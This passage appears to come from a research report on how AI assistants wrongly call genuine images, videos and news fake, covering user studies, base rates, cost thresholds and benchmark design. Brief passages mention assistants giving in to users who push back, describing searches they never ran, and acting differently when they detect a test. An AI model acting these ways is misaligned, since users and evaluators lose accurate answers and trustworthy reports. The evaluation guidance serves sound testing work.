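Users may also prompt false dismissals by asking whether something is fake. In Zhang and Stadie's study, models expressed far more doubt when asked directly about fabrication than when making forecasts. But a good judge would also raise more doubts when asked to look for forgeries, so this result doesn't show that the question makes models doubt genuine evidence too much.

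A better test would ask about the same genuine items in different words, such as "Is this real?" and "Is this fake?". Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute. Lai asked whether articles were "real or fake", while Zhang and Stadie asked only whether passages were fabricated and generally got higher false-alarm rates. But they also used different models and recent news, so the wording may explain little of the difference.

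Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers. When Walters and colleagues required Luna to end its reply with a verdict from a fixed list, it accepted false claims 17.5 percentage points less often than when it answered freely without search. The list included "cannot verify", which may have made it easier for Luna to withhold judgement. The same change could make a model less willing to accept true claims.

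### Other people's claims of fakery

An assistant that answers in a public thread may repeat what other users have written there. Grok seems to have done this with the claims about Netanyahu's six fingers and "unreleased AI tech". It cited the second claim as a reason, but it could have miscounted the fingers on its own from the same misleading picture.

Experiments make this kind of influence plausible. Basta and colleagues found that some models give in to almost any user who contradicts them, whether or not the user is right. But their simulated users argued about questions of fact in a private conversation, not about whether a video was fake. Users can also push an assistant toward the truth, as when objections led Grok to accept, for a day, the photograph of the girl in Gaza. Showing an assistant the same genuine video with and without the accusing comments would measure the comments'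 effect.

Assistants can also pick up claims of fakery from a web search. Walters and colleagues warn that a model may repeat a misleading search snippet without opening the page. Suppose a fact-checker's headline reads "Is this video of the prime minister AI-generated?" but the article concludes that the video is real. A model that reads only the headline would see a reason to doubt the video and miss the evidence that it is real.

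## How often doubted evidence is genuine, and what each error costs

The harm a suspicious assistant does depends on how much of what people ask it about is true. If nearly all of it is false, the assistant's doubts are seldom wrong. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined the mix of true and false posts that users asked Grok about on X. They took a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true, which gave them 47,899 requests. After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had true-or-false verdicts from Grok on 19,042 posts, of which Grok judged 51.4% true.

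If the verdicts are right, a user who doubts a post enough to ask about it is about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. Other collections of claims have a very different mix:

| Collection | Share that is true |
|---|---|
| News in general, as Acerbi and colleagues assumed | 95% |
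| Posts that X users asked Grok about | 51.4%, by Grok's verdicts |
| Community Notes on the same posts | 27.3% of notes call the post "not misleading" |
| Claims rated by 39 fact-checking organisations | 8% |

The 8% figure covers 115,952 verdicts and rises to 11% if "mostly true" counts as true. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. One outlier, Wisconsin Watch, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. It answers readers' questions with a yes or no, much as Grok does, so the low figures elsewhere probably reflect which claims fact-checkers choose. An assistant that based its prior on published fact checks would estimate that about nine in ten doubted claims are less than true, but on X the figure seems closer to half.

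Community Notes contributors can write that a post is not misleading, but X displays only notes that call a post misleading. In this sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes in support of 1,557 posts, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for critical notes. X says it plans to let supportive notes appear. Until it does, someone who wrongly doubts a genuine post is unlikely to find a published confirmation, which makes the assistant's answer more important.

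### How far to trust the 51.4%

The figure rests on Grok's own verdicts, which is a serious weakness given Grok's record. Wack and Warren therefore had Perplexity judge a sample of 600 requests using web search, without seeing Grok's answers. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it disagreed with 15.8% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20.2% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right each time, about one in five of those "false" verdicts rejected a true claim.

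These two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the overall share. Counting each request separately, Grok's true share was 46.9%, because false posts drew more requests than true ones. Treating Perplexity as correct gives:

0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 = 0.502

The first term is the share of requests that both models judged true, and the second is the share that Grok judged false and Perplexity judged true. The result is 50.2%, with a 95% interval of 46.3% to 54.3%. But two models can make the same mistake, as several did in Full Fact's trial, so their agreement may overstate their accuracy.

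The 51.4% also excludes posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict or no verdict, which were 22% of the posts it answered about. Posts that had disappeared by August 2026 are missing too, and they may have been false more often than the rest.

The study provides very little evidence about photographs and videos. Only 5% of the answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic, and Wack and Warren don't report separately what share of those posts were true. The 5% figure may be low partly because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "factcheck this", but not for "is this real" or "is this AI", which are natural ways to ask about a picture. A post can also be false without containing anything fabricated. The share of fabricated images among those that people ask assistants about is therefore still unknown.

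*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports that Grok's ratings of 100 posts agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A revised version from September 2026, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and three categories (true, uncertain and false). In that version, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

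Grok-3 thus came close to the rate at which professionals agree with each other, but that rate is low. If experts disagree about four posts in ten, their ratings are a poor standard for judging an assistant's accuracy. Agreement rates also don't show which way an assistant errs, so Grok's disagreements could be false dismissals, false acceptances or both. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave opposite answers, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

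### What a "fake" verdict is worth

The error rates from the portrait test illustrate how much the reliability of a "fake" verdict depends on how common fakes are. Claude Fable 5 flagged 100% of the generated faces and 22.7% of the real ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 87.1% and 1.5%, respectively.

Suppose people send each model 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake. Fable 5 flags all 100 fakes and about 205 of the 900 genuine images, so only 33% of its "fake" verdicts are right. Sol flags 87 fakes and about 14 genuine images, so 86% of its "fake" verdicts are right. The same calculation for three base rates gives:

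| Share of images that are fake | Fable 5's "fake" verdicts that are right | Sol's "fake" verdicts that are right | Sol's "real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 33% | 86% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 81% | 98% | 88% |

Each model's error rates are the same in every row, and only the share of fake images changes. Fable 5's "fake" verdict is usually wrong when one image in ten is fake and usually right when half are. Its "real" verdicts would always be right at these error rates, but 132 generated portraits are too few to show that it never misses a fake.

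These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because the error rates come from a single test on portraits and the real base rate is unknown.

Which model is better also depends on how harmful each type of error is. With 100 fakes among 1,000 images, Fable 5 makes about 205 false dismissals and no false acceptances, while Sol makes about 14 false dismissals and 13 false acceptances. Fable 5 does less harm only if a false acceptance is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false dismissal. With 500 fakes, Fable 5 makes about 114 false dismissals, while Sol makes 8 false dismissals and 64 false acceptances, and the threshold falls to about 1.6 times.

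### Politicians who cry "fake"

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to measure what politicians gain when people dismiss genuine evidence. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. All five experiments presented the scandals as text, but in two, some participants saw a video instead.

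In four of the experiments, some participants read no response from the politician and others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true amid so much misinformation, and in the other, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

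Both claims raised support for the politician when made against written reports, by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one of the claims. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

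Against video, only one of four comparisons showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents. That experiment ran just after the American elections of November 2022, when more people had heard of deepfakes and partisan feeling may have been stronger. The wording may also partly explain the difference between text and video. The politician in the video condition claimed that someone had made a deepfake, which is a more specific accusation than calling a written story false.

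The remaining experiment compared the claim about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but not by significantly more than the plain denial. Anyone who denies a true story may therefore get some of the dividend, whether or not the public worries about fakes.

It isn't clear that the claims worked by changing what people believed. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last experiment asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who believed so fell from 44% to about 35%. Trust in the media was no lower than when the politician stayed silent. In one experiment, a fact check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain, but that gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations.

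Schiff and colleagues collected these data between February 2021 and November 2022. Williamson points out in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* that convincing deepfake tools were not yet widely available then, so people may doubt genuine video more readily now.

A later experiment supports that concern. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). The participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a 1-to-7 scale, they rated the politician's leadership ability at about 3.0 after the apology and between 4.1 and 4.4 after the lie. The lie also made them more inclined to think the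 video had been manipulated.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the scandal. In the Grohmann experiment, only about a sixth of the gain in perceived leadership (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from the belief that the video was manipulated. Much of the rest may be because the apology lowered ratings. The sample was also small, most participants were students, and none could vote for these politicians. The experiment shows that a false claim can make people doubt a real video, but not that it works better than saying nothing.

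### When the false verdict comes from an AI

None of these experiments included an assistant that took the politician's side. The closest evidence comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and asked them either whether each was accurate or whether they would share it. Some participants saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some could choose to see it, some saw fact checks by people, and some saw none.

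ChatGPT labeled 18 of 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three as true and four as false, and gave uncertain answers about 13. Participants who had to view its answers were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it labeled as false, and 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines that got uncertain answers.

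Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, nearly all of it from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines. Much of the benefit of a fact check can therefore come from confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT did for only three.

The result comes from an old model without web search, and the estimate for false dismissals is based on only four headlines. Newer assistants are more useful. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. But when people have good reason to trust an assistant, each false dismissal could do more damage, because they would be more likely to believe it and have less reason to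 check it.

An assistant may also cast doubt on genuine evidence with a general warning about fakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested such warnings in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and then made a deepfake version. Each of the 1,396 participants watched one version, and half saw a notice above it that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

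The notice raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when the video was fake, and by 0.73 points when it was real. It made them more suspicious but no better at spotting the deepfake.

The second experiment used a genuine video from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 participants who knew Romney's party, the notice raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points. The notice therefore led some people to reject a fact about a politician as well as the recording of it.

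Ternovski and colleagues caution that their notice appeared directly above the video, whereas people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, at a different time from when they watch a video. An assistant that attaches the same reminder to a particular video resembles the experiment more closely than a newspaper article does. The participants had also seen few political deepfakes in 2020, and repeated exposure since then could have weakened the effect.

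### Harm outside experiments

A false dismissal can also become an accusation, because an assistant that calls a genuine video a forgery implies that somebody forged it. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

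Most wrong answers from an assistant reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that its replies typically had small audiences. The harm grows when someone with a large following repeats the error. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), a draft Community Note wrongly dated a genuine video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note and showed it only to certain users, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them. People then accused MSNBC of manipulation for showing the footage.

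The stakes can be much higher. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues.

### What false acceptances cost

Forgeries can damage people who have done nothing wrong. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study by Barari, Lucas and Munger in which deepfake videos convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals were real. Invented headlines and audio recordings were just as convincing, and the videos lowered opinions of the targeted politician about as much as other fake news did.

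*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. The two studies differ on whether video is worse than text, but both found that a forged scandal can hurt its target.

PsyPost reports on a study in which deepfakes lowered people's opinions of politicians even when viewers realised the videos were fake. Seeing the video twice lowered those opinions further among American participants, although it did not make the claims more believable. Most of the effects were temporary. If this result holds generally, an assistant that correctly identifies a deepfake after the user has watched it prevents only part of the harm.

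Assistants repeat false claims often enough to matter. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Like Wan and colleagues' test, the audit included no true claims, so a chatbot could score well just by being suspicious of everything. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, though at other times it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

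Some costs of false acceptance go beyond beliefs and reputations, as the harmful advice from GPT-5 and the indictment in Texas showed.

These studies can't establish which error is worse on average, because some measure opinions of a politician and others measure belief in a headline or video. Corrections help against both errors, since fact checks reduced the damage from deepfakes and may also have removed the liar's dividend. But fact-checkers publish far more debunkings than confirmations, so a false acceptance is more likely to be corrected than a false dismissal. False dismissals may therefore do more harm than a single experiment would suggest.

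### When to call something fake

An average cost would be of limited use anyway, because the costs differ so much from one request to the next. Suppose an assistant must answer "fake" or "real", and that after weighing the evidence it puts the probability that an item is fake at p. Let D be the cost of a false dismissal and A the cost of a false acceptance, and let correct answers cost nothing. Then:

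expected cost of answering "fake" = (1 − p) × D

expected cost of answering "real" = p × A

Answering "fake" is cheaper when (1 − p) × D is less than p × A. Adding p × D to both sides gives D < p × (D + A), so the assistant should call an item fake only if:

p > D ÷ (D + A)

If the two errors are equally harmful, an assistant should dismiss evidence only when it is more than 50% likely to be fabricated. If a false dismissal does four times as much harm as a false acceptance, the threshold rises to 80%.

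Suppose a user asks about a video that appears to show soldiers shooting prisoners. Calling a genuine video fake discredits the witnesses and helps the killers deny the crime. Accepting a forged one supports a false accusation, but investigators would still examine the video before anyone stood trial. If a false dismissal is nine times as harmful as a false acceptance here, the assistant should call the video fake only when the probability that it is forged exceeds 90%.

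Suppose an employee receives a voice message, apparently from a manager, asking for an urgent transfer of $50,000. Treating a genuine message as fake means a phone call and a short delay, which might cost $50. Treating a forged one as genuine could lose the whole sum. Treating the message as fake therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of forgery is above 50 ÷ 50,050, or about 0.1%.

| Request | D | A | Threshold | If p is 20% |
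|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors equally costly | 1 | 1 | 50% | Don't call it fake |
| Video of a war crime | 9 | 1 | 90% | Don't call it fake |
| Payment request | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | Don't pay until someone has confirmed it |

The harm estimates are invented, and people could reasonably dispute them. If a government were hours from retaliating over the war-crime video, accepting a forgery might be nine times as harmful as dismissing a genuine recording, and the threshold would fall to 10%. The right threshold depends on what the user will do with the answer, so an assistant may have to ask about that.

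The harm each error would do should affect what the assistant recommends, but not the probability it states. If there is a 1% chance that the payment request is forged, the assistant should tell the employee that the message is probably genuine, but that they should still phone the manager before paying. Raising the stated probability of forgery because the stakes are high would count the harm twice and make the assistant badly calibrated.

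The threshold also shows how strong the evidence of fabrication has to be. Starting from a base rate b, the assistant needs:

likelihood ratio > (D ÷ A) × (1 − b) ÷ b

If 10% of items are fake and both errors are equally harmful, a "fake" verdict needs a likelihood ratio above 9 to justify treating an item as fake. In the portrait test, the ratio was about 4.4 for Fable 5 and 57 for Sol, so only Sol's verdict would be strong enough. For the war-crime video, the ratio must exceed 81, and neither verdict would be enough without other evidence. In the payment case, if the request came with a photograph and Sol judged it real with the same error rates, the chance of forgery would still be 1.4%. That is far above the 0.1% threshold, so the employee should phone anyway.

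An assistant can also answer that it doesn't know. If the harm from that answer is U, it is the least harmful choice when p lies between U ÷ A and 1 − U ÷ D. For the war-crime video, with D at 9, A at 1 and U at 0.5, the assistant should accept the video if p is below 50%, call it fake if p is above about 94%, and say it can't tell if p is in between. Saying "I don't know" does more harm when a witness needs people to believe a genuine video soon. If U rose above 0.9 in this example, it would never be the least harmful answer.

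## How to measure calibrated skepticism

An assistant can apply these thresholds only if the probabilities it states are accurate, so someone has to test those probabilities. But many tests can't distinguish good judgement from general suspicion, as psychologists found when they tried to teach people to spot misinformation.

In the online game Bad News, players learn six misinformation techniques. Afterwards they tend to rate false headlines as less reliable, which researchers took as evidence that the game works. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players call more of both false, without making them better at telling the two apart.

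The reanalysis used the whole rating scale. If people rate headlines from 1 to 7, any rating can serve as the cut-off for "true", and each cut-off gives its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotted together, these pairs form a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything moves along the same curve, so the AUC stays the same.

In one experiment, 58 people rated 18 false headlines and three true ones before playing Bad News and four times afterwards, up to 13 weeks later. The original study left the true headlines out of its main analysis and concluded that players had become better at identifying misinformation. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, the AUC had not changed significantly, but players were more inclined to rate headlines as false in all four later tests. The original design was flawed because three true headlines are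 too few for reliable measurement.

In another study, players became more suspicious of one set of headlines but not of an easier set. A test with only easy items can therefore miss a general rise in suspicion.

Researchers still disagree about games meant to inoculate players against misinformation. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report that players do get better at telling true from false if the game includes exercises with feedback (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*).

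*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) explains why a test has to score true items as well as false ones. Someone who rejects a true report about a vaccine, for example, usually ends up with a false belief about the vaccine.

Guay and colleagues recommend measuring *discernment*, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, and also looking at the two averages separately. The second step matters because a treatment that makes people believe everything a little more can have the same effect on discernment as one that makes them believe everything a little less. Discernment also gives equal weight to doubting true items and believing false ones. Researchers who disagree with that weighting should choose other weights, which Guay and colleagues want them to publish before running the experiment.

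Instructions to a language model can backfire in the same way. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash play American adults and rate how believable various claims were, from 1 to 7. They scored it on claims it reported having no factual knowledge about. After they described to it the persuasion strategies common in misinformation, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. Discernment halved, from 0.88 to 0.44. A test with only false claims would have shown that the description didn't help, but would have missed the drop in ratings of true claims.

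The same description improved the discernment of another model, GPT-4o-mini. Adding a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false widened the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims from 1.61 to 2.06 points. But the AUC was about the same with and without the reminder (0.81 and 0.82), which means the model was no better at ranking true claims above false ones. An evaluator who reported only the gap would therefore have overstated the improvement in the model's judgement.

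### Why one number misleads

The Brier score can mislead too. Suppose an evaluator shows four assistants 100 items, 20 of them fake, and asks for the probability that each item is fake. The evaluator codes fakes as 1 and genuine items as 0, and lower scores are better.

| Stated probability that an item is fake | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every item | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0 |
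| 5% for every item | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 20% for every item (the base rate) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% for fakes, 10% for genuine items | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.16 |

The assistant that always says 5% gives a forgery and a genuine photograph the same answer, yet it still scores better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. If it had to give verdicts, it would call everything real and be right 80% of the time.

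Splitting the score into parts exposes this. If b is the base rate, then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b × (1 − b)

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the share of fakes among the items that received it. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, and it is zero for any assistant that gives every item the same number. The last term is 0.16 here, whatever the assistant does. For the fourth assistant, all the items at 70% are fake and none of those at 10% are, so its resolution is:

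0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

The fourth assistant is less well calibrated than the third, because it should have said 100% and 0%, but only the fourth helps a user decide which pictures to trust.

Changing the mix of items also shows when an assistant gives the same answer for every item. If half of the items were fake, the assistant that always says 5% would score 0.45, while the fourth assistant would score 0.05.

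### A test an evaluator could build

A good test needs several features, because different features expose different failures:

| Feature | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Surprising genuine items from after the training cutoff | Treating unfamiliar news as forged |
| Fabrications that are just as plausible | Judging by how unlikely the story is |
| Several base rates | The same level of suspicion everywhere |
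| Search on and off | Denying what the model can't know, or ignoring what it finds |
| Neutral and leading questions | Adopting the user's suspicion or trust |
| Images, audio, documents and reports | Too much doubt about one kind of material and too little about another |
| Repeated runs | Verdicts that depend on chance |
| Scores for hedges as well as verdicts | Dismissing evidence without calling it fake |

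If all the genuine items were mundane and all the fabricated ones sensational, an assistant that rejected anything surprising would get a high score. An evaluator could prevent this by having people who don't know which items are genuine rate how plausible each one is, and pairing each genuine item with a fabricated one that has a similar rating. A true report of a bridge collapse might be paired with an invented report of a similar collapse elsewhere.

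Some fabrications should be genuine reports with one fact changed. Zhang and Stadie found that a filter that removed invented articles let through a genuine article with one figure changed.

The evaluator must also check each model's prior knowledge. Zhang and Stadie asked their models, without search, about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about its knowledge of each claim. Its discernment was 1.27 points for claims on subjects where it reported some knowledge, but 0.28 for claims where it reported no factual basis. Mixing the two kinds of claim would hide how badly the model judges news that is new to it.

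Real and fake pictures should also be matched by file format, because the format can reveal which are real. If every genuine photograph in a test is a compressed JPEG and every forgery is a clean PNG, a high score may show only that the model can tell the formats apart. Xu and colleagues tested specialized detectors on 16 pairings of formats. One detector, GAPL, had an average AUC of 77.6%, but its AUC on the worst pairing was 45.7%, which is worse than guessing.

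An assistant that sees one item at a time can't work out the base rate, so the test has to supply it. The evaluator could say that the same picture came from a news agency's feed, in which 1% of items are altered, or from an anonymous channel where half are. Suppose something in the picture is four times as likely in a fake as in a genuine photograph. A calibrated assistant would then put the probability of fabrication at about 4% in the first setting and 80% in the second.

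With search off, an assistant should say that it can't check a recent event and keep its probability estimate close to the base rate unless the item itself gives a reason to change it. With search on, it should find the reports and use them. The evaluator needs the search logs as well as the answer, because some assistants describe searches they never ran. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels in its trial, so an evaluator should also test the consumer apps, and upload pictures instead of linking to them.

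Each item should come with several questions, such as "Is this real?", "Is this fake?" and "Everyone says this is AI. They're right, aren't they?" In some conversations, a simulated user should dispute the first answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which every model gave up accurate answers when users pushed back. The simulated users should be right in half of the conversations, or the test will reward an assistant for never changing its mind.

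Later turns can also bring evidence. Suppose an assistant puts the probability that a photo is fabricated at 40%, and the user then points to a second photographer's picture of the same scene, which the assistant can find for itself. If that picture is ten times as likely to exist when the first photo is genuine as when it is fabricated, the probability of fabrication should fall to about 6%.

Free-text answers are harder to score than verdicts. The programmer Simon Willison describes an example from Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online sources. Caulfield asked Google's AI Mode for the evidence for and against a picture being a real photo of Shirley Slade. The answer first described compelling evidence on both sides, then firmly concluded that the photo was a fake. A grader could have recorded a hedge or a dismissal, depending on whether they read only the opening or only the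 ending.

Graders should read the whole answer without knowing whether the item is genuine, then estimate the probability of fabrication it would convey to an ordinary reader. An assistant's hedges are uninformative if they convey the same probability for genuine items as for forgeries. The evaluator can also ask the assistant for a probability directly, but only in separate runs, because asking may change the answer.

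Caulfield's example also shows why a test should repeat each question. AI Mode usually handled the misinformation about this photo correctly but occasionally accepted it as true. If an assistant calls a genuine video fake in three runs out of ten, the evaluator should record a 30% false-dismissal rate for that video, because reporting only the majority answer would hide the error.

Repeating tests can't replace using a large number of items, though. The Tow Center used ten genuine items, but an evaluator needs about 460 to measure a false-dismissal rate of about 5% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

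### What existing tests cover

No test described here has all of these features. Several contain only false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on an audit by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used questions built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The audit put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine for the attack.

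The chatbots did better than the search engines, which is good evidence that they resist false premises. But a chatbot that denied every attack on a monastery would also have passed the question about the monastery. Asking why Russia had shelled the monastery would have revealed that it was denying real attacks too.

Tests of image detection more often include both real and fake items. Kim and colleagues report sensitivity and bias separately for portraits, and Zhang and colleagues give separate accuracies for real and generated screenshots. Yang and colleagues also report how many forgeries a model catches when it wrongly flags no more than 5% of real items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 55.3%, and most models caught fewer than 30%. This measure is useful because it holds every model to the same limit on false dismissals. These tests measure how well a model judges images, but not how it responds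 to a caption, a search result or an insistent user.

For news articles, *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* comes closer to measuring false dismissal directly. Each model gave a credibility score between 0 and 1 as well as a verdict, so an evaluator could also check calibration. But the articles are years old. Zhang and Stadie's passages are recent and include both genuine and invented news, but they are all text, and the test uses only one base rate and no search.

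Broader tests of accuracy mix false dismissal with other errors or don't look for it. The FACTS suite uses 3,513 examples to test factual accuracy from memory, with search, from images and from supplied documents (InfoQ, 2026). Its overall score is an average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model wrongly rejects genuine evidence. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union of assistants' answers about the news, 76% of Gemini's responses had significant issues (Tech Brew, 2025), but that figure doesn't separate denials of real events from other faults.

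Full Fact has begun its own benchmark, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

Two of Full Fact's five criteria cover some of the causes of false dismissal, though none measures its rate. Timeliness includes whether a model recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date, and some chatbots did present old information as current. Consistency includes whether a model gives the same answer on different days and to differently worded questions. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. If it added pairs of genuine and forged items to its daily tests, they would be a good way to measure how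 stable an assistant's doubts are.

Developers also test honesty before they release a model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "disclaiming tool results" among the failures that an automated audit looked for. This category would presumably cover a model that dismisses its own web search results. The card's three benchmarks for invented facts ran without search, so they can't show whether a model accepts new information it finds that way.

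A developer can also correct a single false dismissal without changing the tendency behind it. Willison quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about a suspension, connected with export controls, that happened after the model's training cutoff. The notice instructs Claude to confirm the suspension. A test question about that event would show only whether the notice works, so evaluators should choose events that the system prompt doesn't mention.

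### Settling the truth, keeping items fresh and hiding the test

Users most need answers about breaking news in the first hours, when the evaluator doesn't know the answers either. The evaluator can ask the assistant right away, save its answer and the search results, and grade them weeks later. Some questions will never be settled, and these are probably among the hardest, so the evaluator should report how many were dropped from the scoring.

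Published fact checks can show whether some test items are genuine, but they supply few genuine items because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. Evaluators can add genuine items of known origin, for example by photographing a local event, keeping the original files and having a colleague film it from another position. Because these pictures would be unpublished before the test, they are a good check on how an assistant treats a user's own photographs.

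An evaluator who put convincing forgeries online to see whether assistants found them would be spreading misinformation. Zhang and Stadie avoided this by using a closed archive. They collected two weeks of genuine news, removed passages that gave away later outcomes, added invented articles and let the models search only that archive. A closed archive also gives every model the same search results. It can't show whether a commercial assistant would have decided to search, so an evaluator still needs to test some genuine items on the open web.

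Test items can also end up in training data. Benchmark makers usually keep part of a test secret, as Google DeepMind (2024) did with 859 of the 1,719 examples in an early part of FACTS. Secrecy isn't enough for items about recent news, because the next model will learn about the events from ordinary news reports and may learn about well-known forgeries from published fact checks. Evaluators therefore need new items for each generation of models. They can run an older model on every new set to tell whether a better score reflects a better model or easier items.

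A benchmark's forgeries also need to be updated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested image detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and the same number of real images with misleading captions. The detectors caught a declining share of the newer generated images, while their false-alarm rates stayed fairly stable. A benchmark that kept its 2023 forgeries would overstate how well detectors catch current ones.

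Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested, because a long series of requests to label items real or fake doesn't look like an ordinary conversation. It may then search more carefully than usual or become more suspicious, and these effects may not cancel out. The evaluator can reduce them by using one item per conversation and placing it in an ordinary task. For example, a user might ask for help editing a newsletter that mentions a real but surprising event, and the evaluator would record whether the model tries to correct the claim, adds a warning or treats the event as fiction.

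Ordinary tasks also measure how often a model doubts evidence without being asked, which direct questions miss. Zhang and Stadie's models seldom doubted an invented article unless asked. If a model's false-dismissal rate is much higher in the labelling task than in the newsletter task, the labelling rate is a poor guide to how it treats users who never asked whether anything was fake.

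## How calibrated skepticism could be trained

A developer can change how an assistant doubts evidence by retraining it or by changing its instructions. Most of the relevant experiments used trivia, mathematics or puzzles instead of photographs and news, so their results may not apply to false dismissal.

### Rewards for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt doesn't raise the score.

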